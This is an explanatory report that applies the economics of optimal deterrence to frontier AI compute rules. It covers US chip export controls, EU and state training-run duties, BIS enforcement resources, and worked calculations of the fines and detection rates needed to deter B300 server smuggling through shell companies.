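# Optimal deterrence when violations of frontier AI compute rules are rarely detected

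## The rules, the evaders and the enforcers

Compute rules are laws that restrict access to advanced AI chips or computing power, or that impose duties on very large training runs, the long calculations that turn data into AI models. Governments regulate computing power because it is much easier to police than algorithms or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice, states can keep chips from buyers, and a law can specify an amount of calculation.

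Optimal deterrence is the economic study of how heavy penalties should be, and how much a state should spend on catching violators, when catching and punishing them are both costly. Its basic quantity is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to bear it. By this measure, a $1 million fine that one violator in fifty ends up paying deters about as much as a certain fine of $20,000. Compute rules strain the theory because the authorities discover few breaches and many violators trade through shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and hide the real buyer. If a shell company is fined, there may be no assets to seize.

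### Two kinds of rule

The chip controls came first. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China and certain other destinations. The stated aim was to keep China from using advanced computing for military modernisation and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Chips above a performance threshold need a licence, which BIS may refuse, while Chinese customers routinely buy weaker ones.

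A firm in a third country also needs a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the rules cover resales from one foreign country to another as well as the first shipment out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the scope of the rules several times, most recently in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule that added five countries and some overseas data centres and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced.

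The other kind of rule applies to model developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. One Nvidia H100, the chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them would take about twelve days to reach the EU threshold at full speed, and longer in practice.

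None of these laws forbids a large run. A developer breaks them by failing to report, misreporting or skipping the safety work. Detection is weak here too, but for a different reason than in the chip trade. The authorities know who the developers are but can't easily tell whether their numbers are right. Ansari points out that the EU and US schemes rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and that no government has built an independent way to check them.

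This difference matters a lot for deterrence. A company that can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks has offices, revenue, customers and a reputation to lose. It can't dissolve itself and reopen under another name, and a fine tied to its turnover will hurt. Chip control violators are often much smaller operations. They may have set up their company for a single order, and they may live in a country from which the United States can't extradite them.

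The contrast has exceptions. Chip controls also bind big, solvent American exporters, and the largest civil penalties of the past two years fell on such firms. Training-run duties will not always fall on giants either. Ansari reports that the computing power behind frontier models has doubled roughly every six months while the EU threshold has not changed, so a threshold that only a few companies could reach when legislators chose it covers more of them each year.

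The training-run laws are also new. California's took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Chip controls have a four-year record of prosecutions, budgets and black-market prices, so nearly all the evidence on who breaks compute rules, and at what cost, concerns chips.

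### From the seller to the final buyer

Officials use the term "diversion" for passing lawfully bought goods to a forbidden buyer or country. Prosecutors in chip cases usually describe four steps. An American company, most often a server maker or distributor and seldom the chip designer, sells equipment. A front company buys the equipment and states that it will stay with a permitted user. The goods travel to a transit country, lately often in Southeast Asia, where a sale needed no licence or was likely to get one. From there, someone sends them on to the buyer the rule was meant to exclude.

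A front company can be in a business unrelated to technology. In one Florida case, prosecutors allege that it was a realty company in Tampa. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for a Washington think tank, draws on press interviews in which most of the Chinese chip sellers said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas.

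The first sale can appear entirely lawful. The breach shows only later and abroad, when the goods move on, and by then the seller has a plausible customer and address on file. Some sellers catch the problem earlier. Gerut describes an alleged attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million that failed because of one company's compliance controls.

How carefully a seller checks depends partly on what the law requires. A criminal conviction under the export statute requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of the violation, but Grunewald and Fist say it is reportedly reluctant to do so, and they argue that exporters therefore have reason to do only minimal checks. In December 2024 the staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies that ignore red flags with "knowing" violations.

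The chain ends in China, where the law does not forbid reselling these chips and traders advertise them openly on online marketplaces. A dealer who passes a diverted server to a Chinese laboratory may be breaking an American rule, but no local authority has a reason to act. BIS can do little there either because, according to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit its investigations. US law can therefore easily reach only the people at the beginning of the chain, where the transaction looks most innocent.

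### What the law can impose

The table gives the statutory maximum penalties as of 2026. The first two rows come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the chip controls.

| Law | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, criminal | People and companies that wilfully violate | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Export Control Reform Act, civil | Any violator, even without knowledge | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges |
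| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

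The US export penalty figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The government normally raises the flat civil sum each January for inflation, but the online text of the regulation, the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, still showed $374,474 on 6 August 2026.

Training-run fines vary widely. A developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover could owe the EU €300 million, while California could seek $1 million per violation from the same company. State penalties are so small for a firm of that size that any deterrence from those laws must come mostly from publicity and the nuisance of a lawsuit.

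In all but the smallest chip deals, the multiple of the transaction value sets the civil maximum. Grunewald and Fist cite a reported order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the doubled value exceeds the flat sum once a deal involves four chips, and the civil maximum for the whole order would be $240 million. That penalty is severe on paper but useless against a front company with an empty bank account. Economists call such a violator judgment-proof because it has too few reachable assets to pay what it owes.

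BIS itself thinks the ceilings are too low. David Peters, who runs its enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the statute's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". In his prepared testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), he compared the flat sum with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the arms-export law allows. At the hearing he also suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction, according to New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026).

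Two bills would do roughly that. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, from Senators Kennedy and Kim, would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value for violations after its enactment. The Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) announced a House version with the same figures. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) described legislation to raise the fines as still pending in September 2026. A higher multiple would matter to an established exporter, since BIS has already fined one such company the full statutory maximum, but it would do little to deter the owner of a shell company.

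BIS has some tools that do not depend on the violator's ability to pay a fine. It can deny a person or firm export privileges, which also makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with them. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the other side, and the order lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. After a conviction for certain crimes, the ban can last ten years. Losing export privileges is a serious threat to a company that depends on trading in American goods, but the owner of a shell company may register another.

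### The agency and its means

BIS is small for the job, though it has been growing. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. More than half of the added money came in 2022 and 2023, when the United States imposed the Russia sanctions and the first chip controls. Grunewald and Fist maintain that the enforcement budget fell in real terms over the past few years. That is hard to reconcile with the GAO's finding that BIS used much of the new money to strengthen the implementation and enforcement of export controls, but both agree that the workload grew.

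The recent figures, for the whole bureau and for its enforcement unit, are these:

| US fiscal year | BIS in total | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million |

The 2026 total appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The administration had asked Congress to raise enforcement funding by 123 percent that year, and the unit got an increase of about 40 percent. The 2027 request is larger still, at $450 million. The House bill matches it, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* summary. The Senate bill offers $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary, but it was still a committee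 draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his July testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the requested money would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of its officials abroad from 25 to 65. He also told the committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", far more than the full request would provide. Agents have an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). A defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said that most investigations take years to develop.

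Counts of the officers abroad vary. At the February 2026 hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said 11 officers overseas conducted end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Grunewald and Fist counted six in 2025 for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, the region through which most alleged chip diversion runs. Kessler's figure of 25 probably covers a broader category and may include posts that Congress had only just funded.

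The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, about 88 percent of them by officers posted abroad. If the congresswoman's count of 11 officers is right, they averaged nearly 150 checks each that year, across every kind of good that BIS controls. All but 54 checks took place after shipment, so they could at best discover a diversion, not prevent it. Checks in China also depend on Chinese cooperation. Peters told the hearing that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction, though he agreed that year-long delays would be unreasonable.

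BIS's cases produced about $278 million in fiscal 2025: $84 million in criminal fines, $108 million in civil penalties, $81.5 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Kessler's larger figure of $324 million is for the calendar year. Peters concluded that the bureau brings in far more than it costs, which is true whether the cost is the $87 million for enforcement or the $191 million for the whole agency.

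The $108 million in civil penalties is nearly useless as a measure of deterrence against chip smugglers, because $95 million of it came from a single settlement with the design-software company Cadence, an American firm that could pay. The 65 criminal convictions cover everything that BIS polices. The first defendants sentenced that year included people who had sent firearms to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia.

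## Theory: penalties when few are caught and many cannot pay

Whether smuggling still pays depends on how the profit compares with the penalty and the chance of suffering it, which a total of fines and convictions does not show. Jeremy Bentham made this comparison in 1789. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, economists then largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker's 1968 article. Becker put the problem into equations and also examined how much the state should spend on catching people, which Bentham had not.

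### The basic model

The model follows one person who is deciding whether to break a rule. Let g be the gain from breaking it and f the fine. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the authorities discover a given violation and that a penalty follows. Somebody who cares only about the average result breaks the rule when

g > p × f

The expected penalty is the probability of being fined times the size of the fine. A one-in-ten chance of a $15 million fine is an expected penalty of $1.5 million, which will not stop a trader who stands to make $2 million.

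A violator is penalized only if the violation is discovered and the government then wins the case, so p is the product of those two probabilities. If agents notice 40 percent of diversions and the government wins half of the resulting cases, p is 20 percent. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) models the two stages separately for this reason.

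Under Bentham's rule, which Becker later emphasised, the ideal fine is f = h / p, where h is the harm a violation does and p is the probability that it is punished. If a breach does $10 million of harm and the authorities punish one breach in five, the fine should be $50 million, which makes the expected penalty $10 million. People then break the rule only if they gain more than the harm they do. The 1990 paper adds the cost of imposing the fine. In its example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, has a 50 percent chance of escaping, and costs the state $3,000 to fine, so the right fine is $23,000 rather than $20,000. Export cases take years to build, so the cost of imposing fines would be large for them.

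So far p has been fixed, but a state can raise it by spending more, or save money by lowering it and raising the fine. A $10 million fine at p = 10 percent deters as well as a $50 million fine at p = 2 percent, and the second policy needs far fewer agents. By this logic, the optimal fine is everything the violator owns, w, and the state then picks the lowest p that deters well enough.

The best p leaves some people undeterred. Suppose that p × w exactly equals h. The last person whom the penalty deters would have gained almost exactly as much as the harm, so society loses next to nothing if that person goes ahead, and it saves money on detection. Polinsky and Shavell's condition is that the state should raise enforcement spending until

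(h − p × w) × n = 1

where n is the number of extra people deterred by one more dollar of spending. Because n is finite, h must be greater than p × w at the optimum. Economists call the gap underdeterrence.

Few economists would fine every violator into bankruptcy. Risk-averse people suffer more from a small chance of ruin than from a certain loss equal to the average, so Polinsky and Shavell recommend lower fines and more detection for them. Higher fines can also reduce p, because violators spend more on hiding. This is a serious concern in the chip trade, where adding another shell company is cheap. If Congress doubled the maximum fine and smugglers added enough shell companies to cut p by more than half, the expected penalty would fall.

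Actual enforcement tends to be too lenient. According to the 2005 survey, American tax inspectors audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995 and the usual penalty was 20 percent of the unpaid sum, so a dollar of underpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. Fines on companies averaged a third of the harm the companies did. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that many fines could be much higher without exceeding what violators own.

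This advice suits the duties on large training runs, because the developers are rich. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in turnover would save 5 million, in dollars or euros, by skipping required safety work. The EU's maximum fine would deter it even if p were only 1.7 percent. California's maximum fine would deter it only if the state could count at least five violations, even if the state were certain to discover the breach.

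### Whose gains count

The standard model treats some violations as good for society because it subtracts the harm to everyone else from the violator's gain. A person who gains $12 million by doing $10 million of harm therefore improves the total by $2 million. This is reasonable if the rule works as a price, as it does for a factory that finds it cheaper to pay for some pollution than to truck the waste away, but it is a strange way to evaluate smuggling AI chips to a laboratory that the government regards as a military threat.

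George Stigler questioned in 1970 whether illicit gains should count toward social welfare. If they don't, the argument for underdeterrence is much weaker. In the standard model, one more violation reduces social welfare by h minus the violator's gain, and this difference shrinks to zero as deterrence approaches the ideal. In Stigler's version, each violation reduces welfare by the full h, however good deterrence already is, so the state should spend more than in the standard model, until h × n = 1. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving out the gains would call for greater and "possibly complete" deterrence, with higher sanctions and more detection. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) had already pointed out that it may be best to deter everyone if no violator's gain ever exceeds the harm.

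Stigler's view fits the smuggler well. Much of the markup on a smuggled server exists only because the rule made servers scarce, and a government that created the scarcity on purpose has no reason to count the smuggler's profit as a benefit. The view is harder to apply to the final buyer. A Chinese university that studies proteins on a smuggled server gets real value from it, and anyone who weighs all people's welfare equally would count that value. But this is a better reason to narrow the rule than to enforce the present one laxly.

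To deter everyone, the state only has to make the expected penalty exceed the largest gain, g, so the fine must exceed g / p and doesn't depend on harm. The state can estimate g from market prices, whereas h / p is close to guesswork for chip controls because nobody can say with much confidence how much harm one diverted server does.

### When the violator cannot pay

All of this assumes that the violator pays the fine. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when the violator cannot pay in full. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since someone else bears the other $70,000. In the model, f becomes the smaller of the fine and the violator's assets. Once the statutory fine exceeds those assets, raising it adds no deterrence.

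More detection can only partly make up for this. Suppose the gain is $10 million and p is 20 percent. A large enough fine can deter a violator with more than $50 million. A violator with $20 million will stop only if p rises to 50 percent. One with $5 million will not stop even at p = 100 percent, because it could lose everything it had and still come out $5 million ahead. So when assets are smaller than the gain, a fine alone cannot deter the violation at any detection rate.

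For simplicity, Polinsky and Shavell assume that the violator can't use the gain to pay the fine, as when the gain is food stolen from a cabin. A smuggler's gain is money, so if the authorities freeze the account before the owner empties it, they can take the profit as well as the company's original assets. But the owner of a shell company has a strong reason to move the money within days, and investigators may need years to trace it.

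Shavell also found that the judgment-proof problem is milder if the law punishes only carelessness. Consider a small reseller with $2.5 million in assets that faces a $20 million fine if its servers end up with a forbidden buyer. Careful checks on customers cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of a fine from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the reseller is liable regardless of care, the checks save it an expected 6 percent of $2.5 million, or $150,000, so it skips them. If careful sellers are exempt from the fine, the checks remove the whole 10 percent risk, which saves an expected $250,000, so the reseller pays for them. Exempting careful sellers can therefore induce care in firms with too few assets for strict liability to do so. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, which gives small firms the weaker incentive unless the agency in practice spares those that took care.

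This works only for firms that want to stay within the law, because a shell company set up to break the rule gains nothing from being careful. Shavell's other remedies include liability for people connected to the violator, such as shareholders whom a court makes answer for a company's debts. They also include direct regulation, minimum assets as a condition of entry, and criminal punishment. In the chip trade, direct regulation means licences and inspections before shipment, whose effect doesn't depend on the violator's ability to pay.

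A minimum asset requirement would exclude shell companies but also many honest firms. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents cost about $100,000 on average but could cost millions. If the law requires the operator to own $2 million, it shuts out people who could easily pay for the average harm. A young company that wants fifty servers for its own use would be in the same position. Requiring bonds, or penalizing sellers or banks, would exclude fewer honest firms because it puts someone else's assets at risk.

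### Prison as a substitute for fines

Polinsky and Shavell's 1984 paper showed that a state should fine a violator up to the limit of their wealth before adding any prison. A fine moves money from one pocket to another, while a prison term costs the state money and the prisoner years of life. When the fine has reached its limit and people still violate, the test for adding a first, short sentence is

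(h − w) × (people whom the sentence deters) > (cost of the sentence) × (people who violate anyway)

The cost of the sentence includes both the state's spending and the prisoner's suffering. The left side has h − w because people on the margin gain about as much as the wealth they stand to lose. The formula assumes that the authorities catch everyone, but the logic is the same when they don't.

Suppose that 100 people with $1 million each commit violations even though the fine takes everything they have, and that each does $10 million of harm. A one-year sentence would deter two of them, which is worth two times $9 million, or $18 million, and the other 98 would go to prison. The sentence is worthwhile if a year in prison costs less than about $184,000 per prisoner. On Stigler's view, deterring the two violations is worth the full $20 million, so the limit rises to about $204,000.

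Prison is easier to justify if the law reserves it for people at fault. When everyone knows what the rule requires, courts make no mistakes and the threatened sentence is severe enough, nobody violates the rule and nobody is imprisoned. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend this threat whenever fines alone are too weak. Criminal liability under the US export statute takes roughly this form, since prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. But proving what a seller knew is hard, which lowers p. The drop may be large in the chip trade, where the first sale can look entirely ordinary.

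The greater difficulty is that many of the people who organise the trade live abroad. Let d be the amount a person would pay to avoid the sentence, and a the chance that an American court can try that person once investigators have a case. The expected penalty is p × (f + a × d). When a is small, prison adds little deterrence. The test above can still favour it, because people who are never tried do not serve the sentence, so the cost of prison falls along with its deterrent effect.

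Suppose a helper earns $2 million from a deal, has no assets that the government can seize, and has a 25 percent chance of being caught (p). If the helper lives in the United States, prison deters them as long as they would pay at least $8 million to avoid it, which many people facing ten or twenty years might do. If a helper who is caught has only a one-in-five chance of standing trial (a), that figure rises to $40 million. For an organiser in a country that refuses to extradite, a is close to zero, though an arrest warrant still makes foreign travel risky. The threat of prison therefore falls most heavily on participants in the United States, who often earn a small part of the profit.

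Longer sentences are a poor way to compensate for a low probability of being caught, p. People may mind the first years in prison more than the later ones, because much of the stigma comes at once and because they discount the distant future. Polinsky and Shavell show that, if so, doubling p deters more than doubling the sentence. The export statute already allows twenty years, so there is more to gain from raising p than from lengthening sentences.

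Prison also keeps smugglers out of the trade while they serve their sentences, but this does little if others quickly replace them. *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the magazine Caijing (财经杂志) about server dealers in Shenzhen, describes former restaurant owners, gold sellers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners crowding into the business.

### One hundred servers

The Chinese and American prices of Nvidia's B300 server allow a rough calculation of what it would take to deter a smuggler. The server holds eight B300 chips and is barred from China. In April 2026, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen 2026) reported a Chinese price of about 7 million yuan, or $1 million. The Standard's reprint of the story, *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*, gives the American price as about $550,000.

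A firm that buys 100 of these servers for $55 million and sells them for $100 million gains $45 million before freight and commissions. The civil maximum is twice the value of the transaction, or $110 million. The break-even detection rate, above which a violation loses money on average, is 45 / 110, or 41 percent, for a firm with enough assets to pay. If the government also takes the gain, the firm keeps $45 million when it isn't caught and loses $110 million when it is, so the break-even rate falls to 45 / 155, or 29 percent.

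If p is 25 percent, the fine that would deter this firm is 45 / 0.25, or $180 million, which is $70 million above the maximum. Even if the firm also forfeits its gain, the necessary fine is $135 million. The bills in Congress that would allow fines of four times the transaction value would be enough here, since they would raise the maximum to $220 million and lower the break-even rate to 20 percent, or 17 percent with forfeiture. If BIS could treat the $100 million resale as the transaction, present law would do nearly as well, with a break-even rate of 22.5 percent.

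Under the present law, the break-even rate without forfeiture is (r − 1) / 2, where r is the Chinese price divided by the American one. The size of the order doesn't affect this rate, because the gain and the maximum fine grow in proportion. The rate depends only on the markup, which has changed a great deal.

| Prices used | Gain on 100 servers | Maximum civil fine | Break-even detection rate | Break-even rate if the gain is also forfeited |
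|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: $500,000 in the US, $586,000 in China | $8.6 million | $100 million | 9% | 8% |
| April 2026: $550,000 and $1 million | $45 million | $110 million | 41% | 29% |
| April 2026 with a lower US price: $400,000 and $1 million | $60 million | $80 million | 75% | 43% |
| Asking price, December 2026: $550,000 and $3 million | $245 million | $110 million | None | 69% |

The late-2025 figure for China is 4 million yuan at April's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar. The $400,000 price comes from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which draws on the Financial Times and refers to the DGX B300, Nvidia's flagship version of the server. With TechSpot's Chinese price of $1.1 million, the break-even rate is 88 percent, or 47 percent with forfeiture. A lower American price weakens deterrence because it raises the smuggler's profit and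 reduces the fine, which is a multiple of the purchase price.

The last row rests on asking prices. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report of $3 million per server, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a top price of $3.4 million. Resellers also told the Post that B300 servers were out of stock, so few may have sold at these prices. If sales did happen at these prices, the maximum civil fine would be less than half of the gain, and a solvent firm would profit even if BIS caught and fined it every time. Once the Chinese price reaches three times the American one, a fine of twice the purchase value can't deter by itself at any detection rate, so deterrence also requires forfeiture of the gain.

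Enforcement seems to have caused part of this change. Pan and colleagues report that their sources linked the April price rise to both a smuggling crackdown and strong Chinese demand for computing. When a crackdown removes some sellers, those who remain can charge more, so deterring them takes a higher detection rate. Fewer servers may get through and the rule may be working better, but smugglers have more to gain from each remaining deal. A detection rate that was more than enough in late 2025 could be far too low a year later under the same statute.

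In the example, one firm keeps the whole markup, but in practice several people share it. 财经杂志 reports that each added middleman puts another layer between the participants and the risk. Dividing the profit should make each of them easier to deter if each is solvent and liable for the full transaction. A company that keeps $4.5 million of the $45 million breaks even at a detection rate of only 4 percent. Sensible owners would not run that risk with a company that has anything to lose, which makes a shell useful at that point in the chain.

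Suppose the buyer of the 100 servers is a shell with $1 million, and its owner moves the profit abroad before anyone investigates. Even if BIS catches the shell every time, it collects only $1 million and the owner keeps $44 million. If the profit is still in the shell's account, the government can collect up to $46 million, and the break-even detection rate is 98 percent.

Seizing the servers is much more effective. If the authorities stop the shipment before delivery, whoever paid for it loses $55 million and never receives the $45 million profit. Even with only $1 million of other assets at stake, the break-even rate is 45 / 101, or 45 percent. At the December asking price, it is 81 percent. The loss may fall on the Chinese buyer if the buyer paid in advance, but buyers who expect such losses will pay less for smuggled servers. Stopping shipments before delivery is difficult, however,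 because BIS does nearly all of its end-use checks after shipment.

### Watching past offenders more closely

In his 1988 paper *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Winston Harrington proposed a way to get more compliance out of limited fines. He was trying to explain why American firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

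His explanation was that an agency can treat firms differently according to their records. Firms in good standing face few inspections and light penalties. A firm that fails an inspection goes on a watch list, where inspections are frequent and fines are high. It can leave the list by passing a later inspection. A listed firm therefore has reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to return to lenient treatment.

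A simple version shows how strong the second reason can be. Suppose that the law caps the fine, F, at $100,000. In each period the agency inspects 10 percent of firms in good standing (p1), whom it lists but does not fine, and 50 percent of listed firms (p2). Let b be the value that a firm puts today on a dollar one period from now, say 95 cents. A listed firm complies if its gain from violating is no more than

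p2 × F × (1 − b + b × (p1 + p2)) / (1 − b + b × p1)

With these numbers the limit is about $214,000 per period, more than four times the $50,000 expected fine. The scheme also requires few inspections. A firm that could gain $200,000 spends on average one period in six on the list and the rest in good standing, so the agency inspects it one period in six. If the agency inspected all firms at that rate regardless of their records, the expected fine would be about $16,700 and this firm would never comply.

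The agency gets partial compliance, since the firm obeys only while it is on the list. That may be acceptable for chimney smoke, but not if one violation sends a thousand advanced chips to a military laboratory, where they will run for years. The puzzle may also be less common than Harrington's followers assumed. In Norway, environmental inspectors rarely fine firms for minor breaches, which are widespread. Serious breaches are less common, and firms that commit them face credible threats of harsh punishment, much as the basic model would predict.

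A worse defect, for chip smugglers, is that the threat of listing deters a firm only if complying is its only way off the list. In the example, good standing is worth about $323,000 more than a place on the list to a firm with a $200,000 gain. But if its owner can close the company and open another with a clean record for $5,000, being listed costs the owner only $5,000. The owner then violates every period and replaces the company in one period out of ten on average, which costs an average of $500 a period. Higher fines for listed firms don't help, because such an owner never stays on the list long enough to pay them.

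A company formed for a single order doesn't even need a replacement. It has no future business to lose, so b is zero. It also starts in good standing, where penalties are lightest, and closes before the agency can move it to the list.

BIS could respond by attaching the record to something harder to replace than a company, such as the owner, the delivery address or the data centre that receives the servers. It could also start every new buyer on the watch list and let it earn good standing through clean inspections. A new company would then give its owner no advantage, and a smuggler would have to trade honestly for a while before each violation. Honest start-ups would face delays and extra paperwork, and inspectors would have to cover many more firms.

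Harrington's scheme suits large exporters and AI developers much better. A server maker that has broken the rules once will apply for licences again next year under the same name, and a large developer is just as tied to its name. Closer scrutiny therefore punishes these firms, and an agency can impose it even where the legislature has set the fine too low.

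## Theory: keeping worse violations more costly than lesser ones

Marginal deterrence is the incentive for someone who will break a rule whatever the penalty to choose a lesser violation over a worse one. George Stigler named the idea in 1970. His essay, reprinted as *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000.

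The cheapest policy in the basic model is to employ few inspectors and impose the maximum fine for every violation. Under that policy, a dealer who has decided to smuggle one server has no reason to stop at one.

Chip smugglers make at least four choices of this kind: how many chips to move, which generation to move, whether to sell to a weapons institute or a video-streaming company, and whether to lie if an inspector calls. The maximum American civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, so it rises with the number of chips. It rises with the generation only as far as newer chips cost more, and it is the same whoever the buyer is. Under BIS's guidelines for setting penalties below the maximum, however, officials should consider how sensitive the goods were and who received them.

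### How steeply penalties should rise

Polinsky and Shavell compare a world where each person can commit only one kind of violation with one where each person can choose between a lesser and a worse violation. In both, the best fine for the worse violation is everything the violator owns. The fine for the lesser violation should be lower when people have that choice.

Suppose that a batch of old chips does $2 million of harm and a batch of new chips does $20 million. Each smuggler owns $50 million and has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined. The fine for new chips is the full $50 million, so the expected penalty is $10 million. If smugglers couldn't switch between old and new chips, the right fine for old chips would be $10 million, because the expected penalty would then be $2 million, equal to the harm.

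Suppose a smuggler could gain $11.5 million from new chips or $3 million from old ones. After the expected penalty, new chips leave $1.5 million and old chips leave $1 million, so the smuggler moves new chips. If the state cuts the fine for old chips to $7 million, they leave $1.6 million and the smuggler switches, which prevents $18 million of harm. The cut also draws in some people who would otherwise have stayed out, each gaining between $1.4 million and $2 million by doing $2 million of harm. In the standard accounting, each of them costs society at most $600,000. If illicit gains don't count, each costs the full $2 million, and more smugglers would have to switch to make the lower fine worthwhile.

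The argument assumes the authorities are equally likely to discover either violation. Shavell showed in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) that the conclusion fails if the state can set a separate detection effort for each violation. The best fines for the two violations are then equal, and the state can discourage the worse one by looking harder for it.

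BIS can match its effort to the severity of a violation at some stages of enforcement but not at others. An officer who visits a warehouse to count servers will notice missing ones whatever their generation, so at that stage only higher fines can make worse violations more costly. Once investigators have several leads, they can pursue the one that points to a military buyer and drop the one that points to a small dealer. Agents with 26 cases each have to make such choices constantly.

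Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied a setting like the warehouse visit, where the authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish each level differently. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that a range of very minor acts should be legal. The chip rules already include a legal range, since Chinese customers can buy weaker chips without a licence. The finding also suggests punishing violations just above the threshold mildly.

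### When the shell is already empty

Graded penalties fail against a violator with few assets. In the B300 example, suppose that p is 25 percent and the gain is $450,000 per server, as it is at April 2026 prices. A firm that can pay faces a maximum civil fine of $1.1 million per server. But a shell company with $1 million, whose owner has already moved the profit abroad, can lose only that $1 million, however many servers are involved.

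| Servers in the order | Gain | Expected fine for a solvent firm | Expected loss for the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450,000 | $275,000 | $250,000 |
| 100 | $45 million | $27.5 million | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | $450 million | $275 million | $250,000 |

The solvent firm pays an expected $275,000 in fines for each additional server. At these prices that is too little to deter it, but it would lose money on each additional server if the detection rate were above 41 percent. The fine for a single server already exceeds the shell company's assets, so at any fixed detection rate, additional servers add nothing to its expected loss. The bills in Congress that would double the maximum civil fine would double the solvent firm's expected fine for each additional server without changing the shell's, which would stay at zero.

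Smuggling more could still raise the expected penalty if the authorities caught bigger smugglers more often. In Stigler's simplest case, each deal has the same independent chance p of discovery, so the chance that the authorities discover at least one of n deals is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 percent, the chance is 41 percent after five deals and 65 percent after ten. This matters to someone with a lot to lose, such as an organiser whom an American court can imprison, but the owner of an empty shell company can ignore it because only $1 million is at stake and a new company is available for the next deal.

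Even for that person, deterrence weakens with each deal. Suppose the organiser would pay $20 million to avoid prison. Leaving aside the future profits that an arrest would cut off, the first deal adds an expected cost of $2 million and the tenth adds only about $775,000, because there is a 61 percent chance that an earlier deal has already exposed the organiser. To keep the expected cost of each deal constant, the sentence would have to grow with the number of deals.

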